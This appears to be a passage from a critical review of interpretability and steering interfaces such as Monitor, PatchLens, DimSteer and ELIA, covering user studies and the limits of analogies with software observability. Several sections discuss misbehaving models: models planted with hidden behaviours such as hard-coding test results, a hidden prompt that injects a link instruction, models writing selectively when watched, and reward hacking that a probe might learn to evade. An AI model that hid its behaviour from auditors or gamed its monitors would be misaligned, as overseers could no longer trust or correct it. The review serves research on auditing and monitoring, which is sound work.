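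The three most successful tools work without access to the model's internals. They include text completion, which has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling, which forces its reply to begin with chosen words. Tools that read or change activations helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

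The one clear exception was a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The chatting agent found this behaviour in only one of 16 attempts, but with SAE features the agent found it in eight. The feature labels included AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose the example from 56 models, which makes a chance result more plausible. The agent's sensible follow-up questions make chance a less likely explanation. But prefilling and text completion with a second model's prompts each found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts, so the labels helped the agent but weren't the best way to find the behaviour.

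In another case the agent failed even though the labels were good. The model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. One feature's label described the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to that behaviour. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating. A Monitor user could easily make the same mistake, because a cluster name suggests a topic and the user has to think of the behaviour that might go with it.

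The results in the table also depend heavily on how the auditor uses a tool. Text completion was no better than chat when the agent had to write its own prompts, and in two thirds of those attempts the agent never used it. The second model's prompts raised the success rate with text completion by more than 20 points, while access to activations added fewer than 7 points even where it helped most. If the same holds for people, an experienced auditor with a chat window might do better than a novice with Monitor, and a study that gave the best tool to the most skilled team would overestimate the tool's benefit.

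*AuditBench* doesn't test everything Monitor offers. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* ran 50 standard prompts, collected the top features at each token and dropped the tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool resembles Monitor's AI linter, but the agent couldn't search the features by meaning or clamp them. A better auditor than Haiku might also have done more with the same labels.

Testing on planted behaviours may make the tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which would make planted secrets easier to find than faults that arise naturally. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had helped auditors find planted secrets in earlier work but gave no advantage on behaviour that nobody had planted, which fits this explanation.

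### Controlling a model with sliders

Fewer studies have asked people to steer a model and compared the results with ordinary prompting. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that lets people steer a model with sliders. The tool has Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, write 30 different replies to each prompt. It averages the activations at layer 21 over each reply, then finds the directions along which these averages differ most. A second model reads replies from both ends of each direction and names the direction. For an urgent message to colleagues, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

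When the user moves the sliders, the tool changes the residual stream $h$ at each new token:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \sum_k \alpha_k \hat v_k$$

Here $\hat v_k$ is the unit-length direction for slider $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. At either end of a slider, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the state. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, the text became incoherent when the added vector was about 0.7 times as long as the state. The models and directions differ, so DimSteer's text may stay coherent with longer vectors, but the sliders' extreme settings probably have side effects.

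Sixteen people revised the same five drafts twice, once with the sliders and once by typing instructions to the same model. Half used the sliders first. During the slider tasks, participants were told to rely on the sliders and not on written instructions.

| | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, median rating of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Mental demand, median rating of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
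| Success, median rating of 7 | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| People who preferred it overall | 5 | 11 |
| People who would use it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The reduction in effort is large and consistent, with all 16 people rating the sliders as less mentally demanding. The results on control and preference are much weaker, since a nine-to-seven split is close to chance and even eleven to five isn't significant (p = 0.21). Some people who preferred prompting liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted.

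Slider tasks took between 3.0 and 3.5 minutes and prompting tasks between 5.3 and 6.2. These times are surprisingly uniform given that people were supposed to continue until they were satisfied, so something else, such as the pace of the session, may have influenced them.

People thought they succeeded equally well with prompting and steering, but nobody else judged the texts. Automated benchmarks have mostly found that prompting controls a model better, and Mallavarapu and Gu's study can't show whether that was true here. Hase and Bansal's user study also shows why self-ratings are a weak substitute for a measure of success.

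Participants noticed side effects. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, they gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, which was not reliably above neutral. Thirteen participants used a view that highlights changes in the text.

### Does the benefit come from looking inside the model?

Sliders might save effort simply because they suggest changes that people hadn't thought of. All 16 participants in the DimSteer study said the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for them. Hindsight may partly explain these answers. One participant had said they wanted "more seriousness" before seeing the sliders, then recognised "Formality" as what they meant.

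A language model can suggest changes without access to activations. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people the slider names from DimSteer next to names that an OpenAI chat model proposed for the same prompts. People chose DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but they judged 81 percent of its individual names useful, compared with 84 percent of the chat model's. They saw only the names and couldn't move the sliders, so we don't know how much of the saved effort depends on activations. An ordinary interface with suggested changes and sliders that rewrite the prompt might save nearly as much effort.

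People might feel in control partly because they have a slider to move. A study could test this by including sliders that push the model in a random direction of the same length as the real one. Moving one would still change the text, but not in the way its label described. If people felt just as much in control with these sliders, the feeling would be poor evidence that the labels or directions were right.

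All 16 participants had experience with prompting, and 13 used AI writing tools daily, so the results may not hold for beginners. Beginners might save more effort with sliders, because they find it harder to put what they want into words, or they might be less likely to notice when a slider changes something else. Several participants wanted to use sliders and written instructions together. DimSteer allows this, but the study tested them separately, so the combination that people would probably use is still untested.

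## Which design choices help users draw sound conclusions?

Designers of these interfaces usually choose what to display, what to let users change and what to explain before anyone has tested those choices. The published descriptions of Monitor and PatchLens list the principles that guided their design. Some of these principles are supported by evidence, but nobody seems to have built two versions of such a tool that differ in only one principle and compared how often users reached correct conclusions.

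### Monitor's three principles

Meng and colleagues wanted AI systems to surface the important findings, users to be able to trace any finding to its source, and better understanding to lead to better control.

The main argument for letting AI pick out findings is that nobody can read 46 million activations. In Eidt and Feldhus's interviews about ELIA, users also suggested adding summaries and wanted more automated guidance. But these requests show only what people want to read, and Karvonen and colleagues' predictors did no better with labels than without them. A raw list leaves nothing out, but most users will stop after the first ten lines. Adding one line to a summary about what was left out, such as "the filter removed 140 neurons, including the top two", would warn users when the important neuron might be missing.

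Interfaces give users more help in tracing a finding to its source. Monitor's users can go from a cluster to its neurons and then to their exemplars, though exemplars can hide a label's mistakes. ConceptViz, Li and colleagues' search tool for SAE features, makes some of these mistakes visible. It samples passages at several activation strengths, ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature and by how close their meaning is to the label, and plots the two ranks on a grid. If the label is good, the points lie along the diagonal. A passage that activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the label ends up in one corner, which is how a user noticed the "plant" passage about a factory. A passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature ends up in the opposite corner. The "2001" passages for the neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" would appear there if the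 sample contained any.

The link between understanding and control is the weakest of the three. Zeroing the Bible neurons improved Llama's arithmetic but didn't show why it had made the mistake, so users can control a behavior before they understand it. Steering Anthropic's features changed answers on unrelated subjects even though the features had sensible labels, so users who have a fair understanding of what activates a unit may still not be able to control its effects.

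### PatchLens's five goals

Lincroft and colleagues derived each of their design goals from a difficulty that beginners face:

| Difficulty | Goal |
|---|---|
| Internal states have no readable form | Show them as words, at their place in the model |
| Running an edit is only part of an experiment | Guide the first experiments |
| An edit that changes nothing looks like a broken tool | Verify the example prompts in advance |
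| A result doesn't show its own limits | Put the limits beside the result |
| The model isn't the assistant people know | Say so before the first run |

They varied all of these at once, so they call their advice considerations and not guidelines.

The goal of showing words came from the philosophy workshop, where ten of the thirteen students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps and couldn't connect the usual chart to the model. In the later study, 47 percent of PatchLens users praised being able to see what the model did with their input, compared with 24 percent of Transformer Explainer users. But even with readable words in each cell, some PatchLens users found the grid hard to interpret, and this difficulty was more common among them than in the other group.

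Guided experiments have the most support, some of it from outside research on these interfaces. Lincroft and colleagues cite research on teaching with simulations, in which students who explored without guidance reliably learned less than guided ones. In their own study, fourteen people built new arithmetic patterns after a lesson that demonstrated one. This suggests an easy improvement to Monitor. If its lessons always paired an edit with a control edit to an unrelated cluster, users might copy the control in their own experiments.

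Limited evidence supports verifying prompts before users see them. In a pilot with ten students, two lost confidence in PatchLens after prompts that ended in a space produced misleading output. Lincroft and colleagues fixed this by cleaning up the spaces automatically, and they also test every lesson prompt beforehand to make sure the technique clearly works. But users who have seen only successes may expect every edit to work. I would add a verified failure, such as swapping Texas for California at the last token of the Dallas prompt, which leaves the answer unchanged for a known reason.

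Lincroft and colleagues say they only partly met their goal of showing each result's limits beside it. A patch tests one layer and one token in one pair of prompts, but the output includes no reminder of this. The best evidence for showing limits beside results comes from the apartment-price study, where a note about the particular apartment's unusual layout nearly removed the harm done by too much information. If every cluster carried a general warning that labels can be wrong, users would probably ignore it by the third cluster, but they could act on a specific note such as "this cluster appears in 30 percent of ordinary conversations."

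Before the first run, PatchLens shows three slides explaining that the model lacks much of what surrounds an assistant like ChatGPT. No one measured whether the slides changed what people believed afterwards. Lincroft and colleagues think the harder problem comes later, when a learner goes back to an assistant that has a system prompt and search results, which the inspected model lacked.

### Checking explanations with the model that wrote them

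ELIA automatically checks its explanations of charts for mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from Alibaba, writes each explanation and then splits it into separate claims. A program compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart, and the same model judges whether claims about meaning are plausible. Users see each claim marked as verified or contradicted, with the evidence.

Across ten types of explanation, the share of verified claims ranged from 86.8 to 100 percent. The counts add up to 628 verified claims out of 667, or 94 percent. Eidt and Feldhus write that explanations of circuits got uniformly perfect scores, but their table lists 11 failures among 308 circuit claims.

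A "verified" label often means less than it seems to. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one claim was that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured the answer "Paris". ELIA marked this claim verified because the word's average influence score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "of" mattered, but ELIA never tested whether it mattered in the way described. ELIA also verified a claim about what the early layers do because it matched a "well-established general principle", but such a principle may not hold for this particular model.

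The larger problem is that one model labels the circuit's features, writes the explanation, picks out the claims and judges some of them. For example, the claim that layer 10 has a feature for country-related terms passes because it matches the stored label, "Identifying country-related terms", and it would pass even if that label were wrong. The check also misses any claim that the model fails to pick out.

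A high pass rate can be a bad sign, because a checker that misses more false claims passes more claims overall. Suppose an explanation makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and no checker ever rejects a true one. An independent checker that catches 8 of the false claims passes 92 claims, of which 2 are false. A checker that shares the writer's misconceptions might catch only 2, so it passes 98, of which 8 are false.

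Eidt and Feldhus recognise the risk of circularity. They rely on the program where they can, limit the model with fixed rules and synonym lists, and run it at temperature 0. The program is the most convincing part, because its checks don't depend on the model. Temperature 0 only makes the model repeat its verdict, right or wrong. A better test would be to plant errors in correct explanations, for instance by swapping layer numbers or feature names, and count how many the checker catches. A second model as judge would also help, though models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes.

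### Default views and failed edits

Monitor ranks neurons by activation by default, so a user who never asks for attribution sees mostly neurons that echo the prompt. It is unclear whether offering several views is better than offering one. Students rated ELIA's heatmap page significantly lower than its other two pages on clarity, ease of use and plausibility, but these ratings don't measure whether the students' conclusions were right. PatchLens has a single grid, and Lincroft and colleagues turned down a request to patch several places at once because the results would be harder to interpret.

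A second view is most useful when it can contradict the first. Monitor could keep one list and flag any neuron that ranks near the top by activation and near the bottom by attribution, like the "berry" neuron in the earlier example. In their survey of interfaces to model internals, Huang and colleagues recommend showing a simple view first and more detail on request. They cite research in which explanations worked best when people asked for them or when a system had surprised them. However, people are rarely surprised by their own wrong hypotheses and may not ask for more detail, so some checks should appear by default.

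PatchLens's result grid colours the cells that changed downstream of a patch, so a user can see that the patch ran even if the answer stayed the same. Monitor could likewise show how much an edit changed the probability of the answer.

Keeping failed attempts on the screen also helps. Suppose turning down an irrelevant cluster changes Llama's answer 10 percent of the time. A user who tries ten irrelevant clusters has a 65 percent chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of finding at least one that appears to work. If the interface shows the nine failures next to the success, the user has a reason to doubt that the cluster matters.

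Showing replies with and without an edit side by side also helps users avoid crediting the edit with something the model would have written anyway. The Assistant Axis demo on Neuronpedia does this, and ConceptViz generates replies at several steering strengths. In one ConceptViz session, a user steered the plant feature on a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Turning the feature up produced more botanical words, and turning it down produced more about surroundings and feelings. The unsteered reply was about the garden too, so a user who saw only the steered reply would have given the feature too much credit. But two replies can differ by chance, and a second unsteered reply would show by how much.

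### Controls that do nothing

DimSteer's users may have felt in control partly because they had a slider to move. *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, provides some evidence of such an effect from social media. It reports that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, and often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match what they had asked for. After a failed clamp, a Monitor user could likewise blame themselves for picking the wrong neurons when the hypothesis was actually wrong.

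Later evidence suggests that the placebo effect of control settings is much smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each setting, and others had no setting or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Hsu and colleagues estimated a gain in satisfaction of 0.13, compared with about one point on a seven-point scale in the 2018 study.

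Only 28 percent of the people with the sham slider used it, which diluted the average effect. Among those who did, the chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio for the working slider was 1.3, and both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no effect. These results don't suggest that the working slider made people feel more in control than the sham did, so feeling in control is poor evidence that an interface control works.

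In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) cast doubt on the idea that having a choice makes people overestimate their control. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it improved their chances.

Monitor's users explain causes, which none of these studies asked people to do. Hsu and colleagues mention a closer case, an "emotion meter" for writing that people judged accurate even though it gave random readings. They also note that participants in the 2018 study easily found reasons why unexpected posts fitted the setting. A list of cluster names gives users at least as much to build such reasons from.

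### A sham-steering experiment

To test this, researchers could give people a wrong answer from Llama and a control labelled with a plausible cause, such as "currency". Each person would get one of three versions:

- In the working version, the control turns down the neurons with that label.
- In the sham version, it turns down other neurons from the same layers, chosen so that the residual stream changes by the same amount.
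- In the rerun version, it changes no activations and just generates a new reply.

The sham change has to be as large as the real one, which probably wasn't true of the 500 random neurons in Meng and colleagues' test. The rerun version corresponds to Hsu and colleagues' swap button and measures what people conclude from ordinary variation between replies. Every participant should have to use the control, since many people in the feed experiment didn't. The researchers should also tell participants beforehand that some controls are shams, which is more honest and makes the task closer to what a careful user does.

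Afterwards, each person would say whether the labelled neurons caused the wrong answer and how sure they are. The researchers would need to choose questions for which they had already established the cause on many prompts. If 80 percent of people with the working control and 70 percent with the sham control said yes, most of the yes answers would have nothing to do with the neurons. Reliably detecting that 10-point gap would take about 290 people per version, far more than the 16 who tried DimSteer's sliders.

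The same experiment could compare interfaces. With a good design, fewer people would believe the sham control works, and people given a working control would not come to doubt it.

### One session in two interfaces

Suppose the rupee explanation for the berry question is wrong, and Llama is just unsure how many times "r" appears. The numbers here are invented.

In an interface much like today's Monitor, a user asks "How many rs are in berry?" and Llama answers zero. The interface lists clusters of neurons, including one about Indian cities and one about currency. The user turns down the cities cluster, and Llama still answers zero. The new reply replaces the old one, and the user moves on. Turning down the currency cluster changes the answer to two. The user opens that cluster and finds that every neuron in it has a sensible label about money. Every check the interface offers has now supported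 the user's mistaken conclusion that Llama read "rs" as rupees.

In the other interface, the user starts with the same idea and turns down the same clusters. The failed attempt with the cities stays in a list at the side. For the currency edit, the interface generates ten replies with the edit, ten with a sham edit of the same size, and ten with no edit. Llama answers "two" in six of the replies with currency turned down, five with the sham edit, and two with no edit. Disturbing the model seems to help, but which neurons the user disturbs doesn't seem to matter much.

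The interface then offers the same question with "the letter r" in place of "rs". Llama answers zero again, and the currency cluster no longer appears in the list. The user still doesn't know why Llama miscounts, but rules out the rupee explanation.

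## How far does the comparison with software observability hold?

Programmers debugging software commonly keep a list of failed fixes and rerun a program to see whether an error comes back. Monitor also takes some of its vocabulary from software engineering. Transluce calls it an observability interface, and the AI linter is named after linters, which check source code for likely mistakes. These terms suggest that a person can debug a model much as an engineer debugs a program.

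### Two meanings of observability

The older meaning of observability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other physical systems. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behaviour, and its outputs as the quantities we can measure directly. A system is observable if we can work out its state by measuring its outputs for a while.

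Take a car moving at constant speed along a straight road. Its state is its position $p$ and its speed $v$, which change each second according to

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t$$

Suppose a car moves at constant speed, and its state consists of its position and speed. If we measure only its position, and it is at 10 metres and then at 13 metres one second later, its speed must be 3 metres per second, so we know the whole state. If we measure only its speed, we get 3 metres per second whether the car started at 10 metres or at 500, so we can't work out its position. The car's state is therefore observable from its position but not from its speed.

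Software engineers use the word "observability" more loosely. A running service produces logs (timestamped records of events), metrics (numbers such as the error rate) and traces (the path of one request through the service). Engineers call the service observable if they can use these records to answer questions they didn't anticipate, such as why payments fail only for customers with a gift card and an old phone. They use "monitoring" to mean watching for problems they already expect. Despite its name, Monitor is therefore an observability tool in the software sense.

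Kalman's observability is about inferring a system's internal state from its outputs, but Monitor can read every neuron in Llama directly. The difficulty is interpreting the numbers. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the Northeastern computer scientist says that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while his field can look at billions of signals in minutes. He reduces the problem to two questions: what information a network has and what information it uses. Kalman's theory doesn't help with either, because an engineer who measures a car's position already knows what the number means.

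Some researchers use "observable" in yet another way. Chris Olah of Anthropic has said that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He presumably means that we may never find units that make sense of the network's numbers with our tools, even though the numbers themselves are available.

### Recovering a model's state from its text

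Kalman's question does matter to people who can see only a model's text. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, Soatto and colleagues treat a language model as a dynamical system and ask whether its text reveals its state. They define the state as the window of tokens that the model uses to produce the next one. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest. If the window held only four tokens, anyone who had read the last four would know the entire state.

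Given a model's weights, the text in its context window fully determines its activations. Computing them requires the weights, so a user of a closed model can read the text, but only the company can inspect the activations.

The answer changes if the provider adds a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different one-token system prompts and always took the most likely next token. As many as 35 percent of the prompts led to identical text in GPT-2, and 20 percent in LLaMA-2-7B. The internal states differed, but a reader couldn't have told them apart from the text. These percentages are likely to be too high for ordinary chatbots, whose system prompts are much longer and probably leave clearer marks on the text. When the researchers optimised a user message to expose the differences, the largest group of GPT-2 prompts with identical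 output shrank to about 1 percent of the prompts.

Liu and colleagues also built a hidden prompt, a vector that matches no word, that does harm later in the output. With it, LLaMA-2-7B's answer to "Are large language models dangerous?" began with the same sentence as without it, but then included an instruction to visit a link. Anyone reading that first sentence would have seen nothing wrong, while someone comparing activations could have seen that they were unusual. This is a good argument for inspecting activations as well as text, although a list of neuron labels might not have explained the difference.

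### Matching the parts

| In software | In these interfaces | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A linter checks code against written rules without running it | The AI linter groups active neurons by their labels | The AI linter needs a conversation, has no rules and doesn't flag mistakes |
| A debugger shows a program's variables and lets an engineer change one | Clamping sets neurons to chosen values | A clamp often changes 50 or 500 neurons at once |
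| A breakpoint stops a program at a chosen line | A user edits activations at one token | Monitor reruns Llama with the edit and doesn't pause it |
| A trace records which parts of a service handled a request | A circuit graph links the features behind an answer | The graph estimates influence and drops weak links |

The AI linter is the worst match, because it is more like the tools that group similar error messages so that an engineer doesn't have to read thousands of them. Clamping is the best match, because an engineer who suspects a variable can also change its value and see whether the error goes away.

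Another software tool, the diff, lists what changed between two versions of a program. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that this helps an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning planted. The comparison makes sense because fine-tuning, the paper also reports, reuses functions that the neurons already had.

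### What the comparison gets right

A benchmark can find only the failures that its writers thought to test. After a single wrong answer, Monitor's clusters led Meng and colleagues to ask whether Bible verses affect Llama's arithmetic, a question nobody would have written a test for. Users can also search for any concept and can trace a cluster to its exemplars much as an engineer traces an alert to the log lines behind it.

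In some ways a model is easier to investigate than a program. Software engineers have to decide in advance what to log, and they often can't reproduce a failure that depended on timing or on data that has since changed. Llama's reply depends on its weights, the input text and the random choice of tokens. Anyone who has all three can replay the conversation and read activations that nobody saved the first time, though the values may differ very slightly between machines.

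### Where it breaks down

Engineers choose the names in their code. The name `exchange_rate` may be bad or outdated, but an engineer can check it by reading the lines that compute the variable. A neuron's label is a guess that another model generates afterwards. Llama's weights are also open, but we can't tell from reading them whether a label like "currency" is right.

This objection may weaken as models grow. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important update but thinks some of the reaction was hype, and warns against comparing the 90 percent with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent. Even if the estimate is right for Qwen, it may not hold for Monitor's Llama, which is a quarter of the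 size, and a neuron with one main function can still be labeled incorrectly.

A log line such as "payment failed at 14:02" records an event. The equivalent in Monitor is an activation, such as 2.3 at the seventh token, which is exact. The label is an interpretation of that number, and a cluster name is an interpretation of several labels. An engineer can usually trust that a logged event happened and look for its cause, but a Monitor user has to check whether the event a label describes happened.

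Programs also have specifications, or at least someone who knows what each part is for. In the O'Reilly podcast interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, says that models are "almost grown". His team studies them by turning parts off and watching what stops working, as one might with a mouse. A user can tell that the reply to the berry question is wrong because the question has a correct answer. But nothing specifies what the currency neurons should do on that question, so the user can't tell whether they are faulty or working normally.

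An edit to a model's internals affects more of its behavior than a fix usually does in a program. When Anthropic turned up one feature, the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most replies. *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, reports the effects of much smaller changes. Each of a model's 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time, and the model was asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about one in 26, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

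However, most of those pushes did not change who the model said it was. A program might do worse in a similar test, because changing a random line often stops it from running. But an engineer can look up what calls a function before changing it, while a user who clamps a neuron has only estimates of its influence.

A clamp also leaves the weights unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the same fault. A debugger doesn't fix the program either, but an engineer who finds the bad line can rewrite it, and models have no obvious counterpart to that step. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as deleting a button from a program's menu leaves the function behind it in place.

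### What most "AI observability" products record

Most products sold as observability tools for language models don't look inside the model. They record prompts, replies, tool calls, response times and costs. For example, Atoyan, Relph and colleagues announced three "observability features" for Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses: a timestamped activity log, metrics for each request to a language model, and dashboards that customers can rearrange.

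Records like these can show why replies became slow or why a bill doubled. For the berry question, they might contain the question, the answer "zero", the number of tokens and the time taken, but nothing about rupees. Buyers can tell which kind of product they are being offered by asking whether it works with any closed model, because a product that does isn't reading activations.

### Docent

Transluce's Docent also works on text, but the questions it handles are closer to Monitor's. It is used to analyse transcripts, which record what an AI agent read, wrote and did during a task. A large test can produce thousands of transcripts, so language models read them first. A user can describe a behaviour in words, such as an agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass, and look at the places where it seems to occur.

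Docent's findings are easier to check than Monitor's. A user can check whether an agent cheated by reading the relevant passage, but to check a neuron's label they have to read and interpret more exemplars. Transluce reports that many organisations use Docent, probably in part because it also works on closed models.

Software observability misses anything the agent didn't write down. People who run their own agents can record the system prompt, so the hidden-prompt problem that Liu and colleagues describe mostly disappears for them. But an agent's written reasoning may still leave out what matters. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), reports that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching.

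### Probes in production

Companies that run models at scale can read activations with probes, small classifiers like those Chen and colleagues used to read a chatbot's inferences about its user. Booth reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In software terms this is monitoring, since each probe detects something chosen in advance. Probes can run on every conversation, whereas Monitor lets a user investigate any question, but only about one conversation at a time.

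Goodfire built probes with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal data in text. Goodfire had to train them on synthetic data to avoid using real customers' details, but they needed to work on real production data. This is hard to achieve, and the probes in Chen and colleagues' dashboard did much worse with real users than on invented conversations. Goodfire therefore compared how well several types of probe handled the shift from synthetic to real data.

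One type of probe used SAE features from a lightweight "sidecar" model, which presumably reads the same text as the main model. Such a probe can't explain the main model's behaviour because it measures only the sidecar. That doesn't matter for this job, because whether a message contains someone's address depends on the message, and any model that reads it well enough can detect the address.

Detecting misconduct is different, because the signal has to come from the model that is misbehaving. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. These results don't establish the title's claim that the models know. The signal could track something that usually accompanies cheating, such as an answer key in the files, even if the model doesn't know it is cheating. This may matter little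 for an alarm until the model cheats in a new way, without whatever the signal tracks.

Alarms are also hard to use when the event is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves cheating, and a probe catches 95 percent of those runs but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 runs it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9 percent of alarms would be correct. A person or a second model would still have to read the flagged transcripts.

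An interface like Monitor could help people decide what to watch for. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their exemplars, labels and effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron that a user finds by searching could therefore serve as a rough alarm until someone collects enough examples to train a probe.

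Goodfire has since used a probe's signal in training to penalise models for cheating. Booth describes a test in which models solving mathematics puzzles could find the answers in a file they had been told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says the technique sharply reduces cheating, but has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

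Training the model on the probe's signal could make the probe less useful as an alarm. A programmer whose pay fell with every logged error could earn more by fixing the errors or by deleting the lines that log them. Similarly, the model might learn to cheat without setting off the probe, and the alarm rate would fall just as it would if the model had stopped cheating. To tell the two apart, Goodfire would need a measure of cheating that wasn't used in training, such as a record of whether the model opened the file.
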